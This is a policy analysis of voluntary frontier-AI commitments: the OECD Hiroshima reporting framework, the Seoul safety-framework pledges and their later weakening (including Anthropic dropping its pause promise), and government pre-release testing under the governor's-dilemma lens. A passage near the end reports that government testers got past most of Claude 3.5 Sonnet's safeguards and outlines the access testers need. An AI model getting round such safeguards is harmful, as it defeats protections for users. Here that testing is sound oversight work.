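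More usefully, Bogen and colleagues asked in their survey whether completing the questionnaire had encouraged organisations to change their internal policies, but their published findings give no tally of the answers. The survey drew 110 responses, but the researchers recruited people through professional networks and mailing lists, and many respondents had never submitted a report. The researchers' employers and funders also have ties to the industry. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to the Brookings Institution, which published the study, and one of the study's ten authors has since joined Amazon's cloud division.

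### The revised questionnaire and the second round

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026 at an industry event called Tech7, alongside the G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris. According to OECD (2026), the new version has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, and it covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It also combines tick-box answers with written explanations, which makes it easier to count how many organisations report a practice.

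The official messages from the launch, which took place under France's G7 presidency, focused on participation rather than stricter checks. According to IT-Online, Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, said the simpler process would particularly help small and medium-sized companies. First-year participation had been low for a G7-backed initiative, and Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* called the results modest.

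The OECD received 31 reports between June and September 2026, and its public list for the year had grown to 35 by 30 November. French organisations, absent in 2025, submitted ten of the 35. Japanese organisations submitted the most reports of any country in the first round. Both countries had led the G7 process at some point, so government promotion probably helps to recruit participants, especially in the government's own country.

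More than 50 organisations pledged at the launch to use the new version, but only about 20 of them had reports on the list by the end of November. The OECD first encouraged organisations to report by 1 September to be included in its next analysis. It later set the cut-off at 15 January 2027, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, so more of those that pledged may still report.

| Developer | Reported in 2025? | Reported in 2026, by 30 November? |
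|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Apparently |
| Amazon | Yes | No, despite a pledge in May |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Mistral | No | No, despite a pledge in May |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |

Meta, Mistral and xAI are the most notable Western frontier developers that have not reported. No Chinese developer has reported either, and the eligibility rules probably exclude them. The rules also exclude organisations from 13 of the countries that support the Hiroshima process, including the United Arab Emirates, where developers are building advanced models.

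### Can comparison change what companies do?

Publishing comparable reports could change companies' conduct without the OECD giving orders. A company might copy a competitor's testing method or discover that its safety team has unusually little authority. A business choosing an AI supplier might prefer one with better safeguards, and a researcher might expose a weak answer in a company's report. UNEP had a similar aim when it helped create a common format for environmental reporting.

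The 2025 reports were a poor basis for such comparisons. Companies chose their own scope, gave few measurements and often referred readers to other documents. A buyer who found a promising answer would still have had to check whether the company followed the practice. Wang and colleagues suggested that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, with enough evidence for outsiders to verify it. The OECD framework provides regular reports, but they leave out most of that evidence.

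Version 2.0 allows some comparisons. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* counts 26 organisations that build or deploy AI agents among the 31 in the second round. Twenty of the 26 reported specific ways of identifying agents' risks, but only eight of the 26 described assessments that also covered the tools, data and other systems an agent could use. This gives the other 18 a specific practice to consider, and later reports could show whether they adopt it. But some may already use it without having mentioned it, so an increase in the number reporting it could reflect fuller answers rather than better practice.

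Companies with strong safeguards have a reason to support closer comparison, since they gain little from a report that looks much like everyone else's, while companies with weak safeguards benefit from vague questions. Participants strongly opposed ranking the reports, arguing that it would punish honesty and discourage participation. Their concern is reasonable, since a ranking based on unchecked answers could reward the company that described itself most generously. But without rankings or verification, a company risks little by submitting a weak report.

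If the OECD asked more demanding questions, it would get better evidence but might drive away companies, which it can't compel to take part. Bogen and colleagues recommend examples of good answers, more measurements, and disclosure of which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked. They also suggest that governments consider reports when buying AI or awarding funds. That would give companies a stronger commercial reason to report, but governments would first need a way to detect false claims.

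### Applying the four tests

The framework gave companies a common set of questions and a public place for the answers, but otherwise asked for little that frontier developers weren't already doing. Many of the code's actions resembled existing company policies or the White House promises, and companies could answer by linking to published documents. The reports may also have disclosed new information, but no one has systematically compared them with the companies' earlier publications.

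The White House scores by Wang and colleagues provide a rough baseline for judging whether OECD reporting changed the laggards, because they use evidence that ends five weeks before reporting opened. Seven of the sixteen White House signatories have submitted at least one report to the OECD: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Those seven had averaged 68%, compared with 42% for the nine that haven't reported. Reporting therefore seems to have attracted companies that already disclosed more, rather than changed the laggards. The scores also partly reflect companies' resources, which would make reporting easier.

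Cohere is a possible exception. It had scored 43%, and it didn't report in 2025 but did in 2026. This shows that a company with a weaker public record can join later, but not that Cohere changed its safety practices to do so. The newer French participants are even harder to assess because there is no comparable record of their earlier conduct.

There is little sign that companies did anything burdensome that they had resisted. They didn't have to delay a model, pay an auditor or publish embarrassing test results. Participants had asked for the structured answers and the separate questions for different roles that the OECD introduced in version 2.0. They had also opposed ranking, and the OECD agreed with them in its 2025 discussion of the reports.

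Of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, 15 had clearly reported again by 30 November 2026, and Google appears to have done so too. The other nine had gone more than a year without publishing a new report. The American developers submitted their first reports after President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, so their participation didn't depend on the administration that had obtained the White House promises. But reporting had never been burdensome enough to test anyone's commitment, and G7 governments were still promoting the framework.

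The case matches several predictions of orchestration theory. The G7 had no permanent staff, and the OECD was an experienced organisation that could help by bringing companies together, though it had no authority over them. It used guidance and public recognition rather than money or threats. As Abbott and Hale found for other international networks, the governments were better at bringing participants together than at changing their behaviour.

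The recognition has little influence on companies, because any eligible organisation can obtain it by committing to the code and completing the questionnaire. The OECD could make it harder to keep by checking a sample of answers each year and publicly delisting companies that had misrepresented their practices. To do this, the OECD would need more staff and access to internal records, and some companies would probably stop reporting.

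## Did the Seoul commitments make companies write safety frameworks?

In May 2024 sixteen organisations each promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The resulting documents are public and dated, so outsiders can check the promise, and the record is clearer than for the White House commitments or the reports to the OECD.

### What the companies promised

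The sixteen original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined in the week before the Paris summit.

The text published by the UK government requires companies to explain how they chose each threshold for intolerable risk and to give examples of situations that would cross it. They must also describe the safeguards that will keep a model below the threshold and what they will do if those safeguards fall short. They may continue developing and deploying a model only if they judge that the remaining risk is below the threshold. In the extreme case, they must not develop or deploy it at all.

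In practice, such a framework is a set of if-then rules. For example, Anthropic's 2025 version set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company tests its models for this ability. If a model has it, the company needs stronger protection against theft and misuse, and is supposed to stop if it can't provide that.

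The companies kept most of the important decisions. They set their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and assess their own models. They can withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, and their frameworks don't need government approval.

### The frameworks that came first

The idea of a safety framework was about a year old when companies made the Seoul commitments. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced it in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September of that year.

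The British government took up the idea within weeks. Before its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, it encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies. On 27 October it issued a guide to good practice, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The guide recommended that companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one and be prepared to pause if the safeguards were not ready. The government noted that six of the guide's other practices came from promises that many leading companies had made in July 2023, the month of the White House commitments.

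Companies responded with statements about their policies, but only Anthropic had a safety framework by the time of the Bletchley summit. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit.

These three frameworks came before the Seoul text and look very much like it. In August 2024 METR compared them and found that each had capability thresholds, protection for model weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting, and plans for accountability and updates, all of which the Seoul text covers. British officials knew that some companies had already published frameworks, since the UK government announced that companies would publish them "where they have not done so already".

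The British government may still have encouraged some of the first frameworks, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs after British officials had recommended thresholds and asked for policies. Only Anthropic's framework clearly came before the British guide. The idea itself came from METR, not from the companies or the governments.

### Who published, and when

The table combines the dates in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* with two versions of METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, one from early 2025 and one from December 2025. It also draws on *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which Wildeford wrote from Paris during the summit.

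| Signatory | Signed | First safety framework | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | September 2023 | Before Seoul |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | December 2023 | Before Seoul |
| Google | May 2024 | May 2024 | Just before Seoul |
| Magic | February 2025 | July 2024 | Between Seoul and Paris, before it signed |
| Naver | May 2024 | By early 2025 | By about the time of the Paris summit |
| Cohere | May 2024 | By early 2025 | By about the time of the Paris summit |
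| Amazon | May 2024 | February 2025 | Around the Paris deadline |
| G42 | May 2024 | February 2025 | Around the Paris deadline |
| Meta | May 2024 | February 2025 | Around the Paris deadline |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | February 2025 | Around the Paris deadline |
| xAI | May 2024 | Draft in February 2025, final version in August 2025 | Draft around the deadline |
| Nvidia | February 2025 | By March 2025 | Probably just after Paris |
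| IBM | May 2024 | Only a summary of its existing AI governance | No framework for severe risks |
| Samsung Electronics | May 2024 | Only a framework for AI that runs on its devices | No framework for severe risks |
| Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | May 2024 | None by December 2025 | Missed the deadline |
| MiniMax, 01.AI | February 2025 | None by December 2025 | Missed the deadline |

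Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the other eight, including IBM and Samsung, as having broken the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) leaves out IBM and Samsung and lists only the six companies that published nothing.

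Sources disagree on whether Zhipu AI, now also called Z.ai, published a framework. An indicator sheet by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that grades AI companies on safety, lists Zhipu's framework as published and partly in operation, but the sheet relies partly on companies' survey answers. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) searched for frameworks independently of the survey and found none public from three of the eight companies it graded. METR's December list still has Zhipu among the companies without one. The institute's main report that winter, *AI Safety Index* (2025), mentions only that Zhipu was developing a plan for existential risk. Zhipu most likely had an internal document or a draft.

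### Endorsement or steering?

Ten of the sixteen original signatories (63%) published a safety framework. This figure overstates the commitments' effect, because three of the ten had published theirs before they signed. Of the thirteen without a framework when they signed, seven (54%) later published one (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI).

For the three pioneers, Seoul looks like endorsement. The commitments were modelled on their frameworks, and signing committed them to a practice they had already chosen. The day the commitments came out, the security consultancy NCC Group commented in *Global AI tech companies unite in historic safety commitments for AI Development* (2024) that the agreed outcomes matched what most of the companies were already doing and would help to keep customers' confidence. That was too generous to the other thirteen, which had no framework at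 the time, although many did test their models.

The case for steering rests on these latecomers. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could have copied Anthropic's framework at any time from September 2023, and they had heard the British government's request before the Bletchley summit. Yet none published a framework of this kind for more than a year. Then all three did so within days of one another, along with G42 and xAI, as the Seoul deadline arrived. The Bletchley request was open-ended and gave companies little time, whereas the Seoul text specified what a framework should contain and allowed nine months. The different results suggest that a clear specification and a deadline mattered.

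Later counts also suggest that the Seoul commitments prompted companies to write frameworks. Companies stopped adding frameworks soon after the deadline passed. METR counted twelve in *Common Elements* (March 2025) and still counted twelve in December. If frameworks had simply been spreading through the industry, more companies would probably have published one in those nine months.

Still, a deadline can affect when a company publishes a framework without affecting whether it publishes one. Microsoft may have had a framework ready in the autumn and held it back for the summit, where it would get more attention. Internal drafts could settle this, but companies haven't released them. Magic published its framework seven months before it signed the commitments, which shows that a company could adopt the idea without having promised anything.

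Signing the Seoul commitments made no visible difference among Chinese companies. By December 2025, none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, and neither had Alibaba or DeepSeek, which never signed. British and Korean officials had little to offer Chinese companies or withhold from them, and a company that broke its promise had little reason to fear the reaction in Britain or South Korea.

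### Other possible causes

New laws may also have prompted the latecomers to write frameworks, but they don't explain why so many companies published in the same few days of February. European officials were drafting the code of practice for the AI Act that winter, so companies may have expected to need a framework anyway. But the code requires companies to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, not to publish them, and California's law requiring public frameworks came later in 2025. Exposure to the AI Act also doesn't predict who published. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, published a framework, while Mistral, a French company clearly covered by the Act, did not, even though France was hosting the summit at which the frameworks were due.

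Company frameworks may also have influenced the law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that they served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. If so, the voluntary Seoul commitments could have helped make frameworks common enough for legislators to require them, whatever effect the commitments had on the companies' own conduct at the time.

Demand from business customers would explain why companies that sell mainly to other businesses want some kind of safety document, and it fits what some of the documents cover. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, concentrates on harms such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. It leaves out nuclear risks and models that replicate themselves, saying research on them is too immature. IBM and Samsung also wrote about the AI they sell rather than about catastrophes. But customers may have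 asked for such assurances at any time of year, so their demand doesn't explain the rush in February.

Pressure from other companies is harder to rule out. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, published advice on what a framework should contain. Three Forum members, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, had no framework when they signed, and all three later published one. Of the ten signatories outside the Forum that lacked a framework, only four did. But the Forum's members are also richer and more closely watched than most of the others, so the difference could come from resources rather than peer pressure. Peer and government pressure may also have reinforced each other, since the Seoul commitments gave Forum members a common deadline and the Forum advised them on what to write.

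The Seoul summit probably led several companies to publish a safety framework earlier than they otherwise would have, and perhaps led a few to write one they would never have written. How much these frameworks matter depends on their content.

### How good are the frameworks?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of nine elements each of the twelve frameworks contains. It does not grade how strict or convincing those elements are.

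| Element | Frameworks that have it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
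| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 | None |

Six frameworks had all nine elements. Three came from the pioneers and the others from G42, Meta and Microsoft, which published at the deadline. These latecomers adopted the whole model, including the conditions for stopping, which is some of the best evidence that the Seoul commitments produced more than paperwork.

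The rest were less thorough and tended to leave out the parts that could cost money. Only those six of the twenty signatories had conditions for halting both development and deployment, which the central promise of the Seoul text requires. Three of the twelve frameworks had no capability thresholds, so outsiders could not tell what would trigger a halt.

Even companies that set thresholds set them differently. OpenAI's threshold for strong safeguards against biological and chemical weapons is met if a model gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely" enable someone to carry out a threat scenario, so a dangerous model might not count as critical if a competitor's model could provide the same help.

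Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, graded the same twelve frameworks much more strictly. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. One researcher scored each group first, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

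| Company | Overall score | First framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Before Seoul |
| OpenAI | 33% | Before Seoul |
| G42 | 24% | Around the Paris deadline |
| Meta | 21% | Around the Paris deadline |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Just before Seoul |
| Amazon | 18% | Around the Paris deadline |
| Microsoft | 18% | Around the Paris deadline |
| Nvidia | 16% | By March 2025 |
| xAI | 16% | Around the Paris deadline |
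| Magic | 11% | July 2024 |
| Naver | 10% | By early 2025 |
| Cohere | 8% | By early 2025 |

The median score was 18%. Scores were low partly because the benchmark, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational, uses practices that other industries had decades to develop. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 51% if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve had on each criterion, so companies could score far higher by using provisions that already exist.

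The three companies that published frameworks before Seoul averaged 29%, and the seven original signatories that published afterwards averaged 16%. The later group met the deadline with less thorough frameworks, as one would expect if some of them mainly wanted to keep a promise. But the earlier group had also had more time to revise theirs, and one of its members, Google DeepMind, scored below both G42 and Meta, which published later.

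Some latecomers also went beyond the pioneers. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belonged to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regarded as leading developers. G42, for instance, was the only company with a dedicated management committee for AI risk, and promised an annual external audit. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies further from the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to make because they are less likely to have to act on them. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is another reason for some caution about its high score.

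Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that an outsider could verify. This was the weakest area across the industry, and the Seoul promise depends on it. Most companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Many also wrote that they "may consider" pausing and left the final decision to executives. Almost any decision is consistent with such a promise, so it is hard to catch a company breaking it.

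The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, published a third assessment within days of the deadline. The group concluded that most of the sixteen companies had not met every part of the commitment. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) names among them Mistral, which had published nothing, and Meta and xAI, whose published documents the group considered incomplete.

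Companies also don't always follow their written frameworks. xAI had promised in its framework to share test results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual report on the model's abilities and safety. Only a few companies have invited anyone to check whether they follow their frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) identifies Anthropic and G42 as the most notable examples, because both had promised to commission outside reviews. Anthropic's promise at the time covered whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures had worked.

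The Future of Life Institute assesses companies' practices as well as their documents. In its December 2025 index of eight companies, the three that had frameworks before Seoul scored well above the other five. Of those five, Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI had signed the Seoul commitments and Alibaba and DeepSeek had not, so signing alone did not lift a company out of the lower group. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) had moved Meta from sixth place to fourth and xAI from fourth to seventh. It ranked Mistral last and gave xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek failing grades.

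### Revisions that weakened the promises

Frameworks can also get weaker after attention from a summit fades. Stelling and colleagues were able to compare versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks because both companies revised theirs during the study.

xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outside experts test its safeguards. The August version only allowed that it "may" give some of them fuller versions of its publications. In the draft, xAI would notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, while in the final version it "may notify" them. The company also removed capability thresholds that had been in the draft. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber abilities.

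Google DeepMind originally defined one threshold as AI that speeds up AI research substantially, for example to double the 2020–2024 rate. The new version refers only to "historical rates". It also replaces the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function" and lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond the risk competitors' models already pose.

Neither company clearly explained why it had made these changes, according to Stelling and colleagues. The Seoul commitments let companies revise their approach on condition that they publish their reasons. Some of the changes may have corrected rules that worked badly, but without a clear explanation outsiders can't tell those from changes that weakened the company's framework.

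### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic, whose framework predates the Seoul commitments, is the hardest case for them. Since 2023 it had promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new level of danger before adequate safeguards were in place. Version 3.0 of its policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to a unilateral pause.

Anthropic gave competition as its main reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the world could become less safe because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It added that the industry had not reached the consensus on risk that the company had hoped for. An executive gave TIME a similar explanation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing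 development*, and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the fixed rule with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with provisions for outside review, recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026 and kept this structure.

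The change had precedents. Version 2.2, from May 2025, already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if its own model added little risk beyond that from competitors without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind and Meta also measured some risks relative to what others had released. Stelling and colleagues report concerns that such rules could lower standards everywhere, since each company that lowers its standards gives others a reason to do the same. The Frontier Model Forum has replied that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage.

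The Seoul promise to hold back a model with uncontained risks makes no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. On a plain reading of it, Anthropic dropped from its own policy something it had promised two governments.

Anthropic could still defend itself on two grounds. First, it explained its change at length, as the commitments require. This defence is weaker than it seems, because the freedom to revise covers ways of managing risk effectively, and releasing a model with uncontained risks would be hard to describe as one. Second, companies choose their own thresholds and may base them on "other relevant risk factors", so a company could judge whether a risk is intolerable by how much it adds to the risk from everyone else. That would satisfy the wording but remove most of the restraint.

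Anthropic's reasoning also shows how little the companies relied on one another's promises. Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same clause. If Anthropic had expected them to keep it, it would have had less reason to fear being left behind by those four, though DeepSeek and Alibaba had promised nothing. A year earlier, Wildeford had described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but each gains by cutting corners while the others hold back. Governments can solve this by making promises credible, for instance through inspection or penalties, but the Seoul text provided for neither.

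The promise to pause did badly on the last of the four tests for additionality, which is whether a company keeps a promise when doing so would hurt it. Anthropic kept the promise while it could meet its own safeguards in time, and dropped it after judging that a pause might make it lose its position. The practice of publishing a framework has lasted better. Anthropic still has one and now also produces risk reports, which may give outsiders more information than the old policy did.

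It is unclear whether the British or South Korean government objected. Neither had a formal way to do so, because the text gives governments no right to review a revision or suspend a signatory. Some observers thought Anthropic had weakened its policy in an earlier change, in May 2025. Rost, who rated voluntary commitments as failing on four of six measures of good governance, found that no outside body could demand a justification for that change or impose consequences. A government could still have protested in public, which would have been an easy way to show that it took the promise seriously.

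### What the summits did next

The Paris summit gave governments an opportunity to examine what the companies had written. The deadline had given companies an occasion to publish, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind updated earlier work that week. But the Seoul text had not made anyone responsible for judging the frameworks, and the politics of the summits had shifted. Britain, which had started the series and co-hosted the Seoul summit, declined to sign the Paris statement, as did the United States.

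At Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union also agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, says they aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Common thresholds would have given officials a say in the content of the frameworks and made it harder for a company to define its own risks as tolerable. At the end of 2025, however, companies were still using their own thresholds, and three of the twelve frameworks had none.

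The next summit was held in New Delhi in February 2026, the same month Anthropic dropped its pledge. The Seoul text had set no deadline after the Paris summit, so the signatories did not have to bring a new framework to New Delhi or report how they had applied the old one.

Non-profits have done most of the detailed checking. METR lists the companies that have published frameworks, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute grade them, and the Midas Project tracks broken promises. No government enlisted these groups, but they act as intermediaries and can embarrass a company that cares about its reputation with staff, customers or officials. Mistral, which signed in May 2024, still had not published a framework nineteen months later.

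## Can governments steer companies that know more than they do?

Officials would have struggled to check the Seoul safety frameworks themselves. To judge whether a company has set a sensible threshold for cyberattacks, an official has to know what its models can already do, and the company usually finds out first. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview identified thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Outsiders could learn about this ability only from Anthropic or by getting access to the model.

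### The governor's dilemma

The four political scientists behind the theory of orchestration later examined what happens when a governor depends on an intermediary with abilities it lacks, in an article, *Competence versus Control* (2020), and an edited book, *The governor's dilemma* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2020). The book bases a general theory of indirect governance on the trade-off between the governor's control and the intermediary's competence.

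Competence can mean expertise, credibility, legitimacy or the ability to get something done. Principal-agent theory treats a competent agent mainly as an information problem, which better monitoring would reduce. But a project summary from the Global Governance Programme at the European University Institute describes power as the more fundamental problem. For example, if only one engineer understands a city's flood barriers, the mayor may be unable to refuse her a pay rise even when monitoring shows exactly how she spends her day.

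Control can also make a partner less useful. A respected scientist may refuse to join a panel that ministers can overrule. An agency that needs permission for every experiment learns slowly, and inspectors who have to announce their visits find less. Giving a partner more freedom can therefore make a policy more likely to work, but the governor risks losing control. The Iraqi government took that risk when it relied on friendly militias rather than its own army to fight the Islamic State.

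Governments face the same trade-off with public bodies. *The competence-control dilemma and the institutional design of European Union agencies* (Rittberger, 2024) applies it to the agencies that help EU governments regulate their common market.

The 2015 theory had two modes of indirect governance, delegation and orchestration. The later theory has four, based on two choices. The governor first either grants authority to a third party or enlists one that already has it. Once the work is under way, the governor either keeps the power to give orders or does without it.

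| | Governor can give orders afterwards | Governor can't give orders afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Governor grants authority** | Delegation | Trusteeship |
| **Governor enlists existing authority** | Co-optation | Orchestration |

Independent central banks and constitutional courts are examples of trusteeship, in which the state creates an institution's authority and then gives up the right to overrule it. In co-optation, the state uses skills it didn't create but keeps its power over the people who have them, as China's ruling party has done with private entrepreneurs and their business skills.

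The balance can shift after the governor has chosen a mode. A partner gains experience and allies as it works, while the governor may lose skills it no longer uses, so the partner becomes harder to replace. The governor may then tighten its control, but lose some of the competence it wanted from the partner. *Competence versus Control* uses this tension to explain why such arrangements are often unstable. A governor can also reduce its dependence on the partner by training its own experts, as several governments have tried to do with AI.

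### What AI companies have that governments lack

Most AI codes have no independent intermediary, since companies promise to control their own models. The dilemma still applies, because a government needs the companies' expertise to reduce risks that the companies create. The government is worse off than a governor with an ordinary intermediary, because a ministry can look for another charity if one proves unreliable, but it can't ask anyone else to make a developer's models safe.

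Developers decide who can test their models, for how long, and whether testers get a version without safeguards. They also have the results of their own tests, including tests of models they may never release. Their staff know how they trained a model and where it tends to fail, which a tester with only a few weeks may never discover. Testers also need enough computing power, because those who can run a model only briefly or a few times may underestimate what it can do.

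Governments have some knowledge that companies lack. Intelligence agencies know about foreign hackers and weapons programmes. Without that information, a company can't easily judge how much its model would help an attacker. Each side therefore has something to offer the other. But a company can release its model without knowing the government's secrets, and having those secrets doesn't guarantee that the government will learn much about the model.

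The American government's dealings with Anthropic in 2026 show how hard it is for a government to avoid a leading developer. Shortly before Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, the Defense Department labelled the company a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that by June officials were nevertheless working with Anthropic on the security of its newest models.

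The idea that control weakens competence applies less well to AI. Anthropic and OpenAI became good at building models with private money and staff, and a government inspection wouldn't take away that skill. But a long review could slow a developer's research, and a company that fears punishment may volunteer less information. The case against government control is therefore strongest where officials need companies to volunteer information, and weaker where they only need access to a finished model.

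### When commercial goals diverge

Orchestration relies on the partner wanting roughly what the governor wants. A company and a government may both want fewer cyberattacks, but only the company loses money when a review delays a model. If a new model would earn $10 million a day, and the company values government goodwill and a safer release together at $400 million, it would accept a delay of up to 40 days.

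| Invented figures | 14-day delay | 30-day delay | 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at $10 million a day | $140 million | $300 million | $900 million |
| Cost at $20 million a day | $280 million | $600 million | $1.8 billion |

If each day of delay costs $10 million, the company would accept a delay of 14 or 30 days but not 90. If a competitor is about to release a similar model and the cost rises to $20 million a day, the company would also refuse 30 days. To change its mind, the government would have to offer another $200 million worth of support or threaten a penalty of that size. Praise and invitations are unlikely to become more valuable just because delay costs more.

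A real review may not delay a model's release at all if the company lets officials test the model while it finishes its own preparations. But the company also decides when the model is ready for officials to see, and competition gives it a reason to leave that until late.

### Building expertise inside government

Britain set aside £100 million in 2023 for an AI taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The United States created its own AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The center has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue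 AI Incident Response Practices*.

Neither body can legally demand access to a model, which limited testing early on. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that the British institute still could not test most leading models before release.

Access later improved, and in late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In most cases the American testers got past the Sonnet safeguards they examined, and Anthropic still released the model. Other developers' safeguards had similar weaknesses at the time, so the result wasn't necessarily a good reason to hold the model back. But Anthropic could make that decision whatever the institutes thought.

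OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the American institute in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials planned to test models for cyber and biological risks and for possible uses in developing chemical weapons. The agreements also covered joint research and work on good practice, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*.

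By then the American centre said it had carried out about 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. OpenAI confirmed that it had given the government GPT-5.5 for national security testing before launch. But officials didn't say which models they had tested or what changes they had negotiated in the new agreements. The evaluations show that the centre had regular access, but not how thorough its tests were or whether a company changed anything as a result.

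Testers need different kinds of access to answer different questions. They can measure what a model is able to do if they have a version without safeguards, and they can use the public version to see whether a determined user could get past the safeguards. They may need the model's weights or details of its training to find out why it behaves as it does. A company can grant the first two kinds of access and refuse the third, or allow too little time for any of them to be much use.

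Secrecy makes it easier for companies to cooperate, since they don't want competitors to learn about unreleased products. It also makes the institutes harder to hold to account. If an institute found a serious problem and the company ignored it, the public might never know.

Testing reduces the information gap, but the governor's dilemma is also about power. A government that knows a model is dangerous still needs a way to act on that knowledge. Without a way to act, state expertise mainly helps by making it harder for companies to mislead officials and by letting officials make specific requests when they try to persuade a company.

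### The executive order of June 2026

In spring 2026, Trump administration officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned order about testing models before release. Reports cited by Tom's Hardware suggest that an early, unsigned draft would have made the process mandatory.

Politico published a later draft on 22 May (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). The White House seemed ready to sign it and had invited top AI executives, but then abruptly postponed the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). President Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June.

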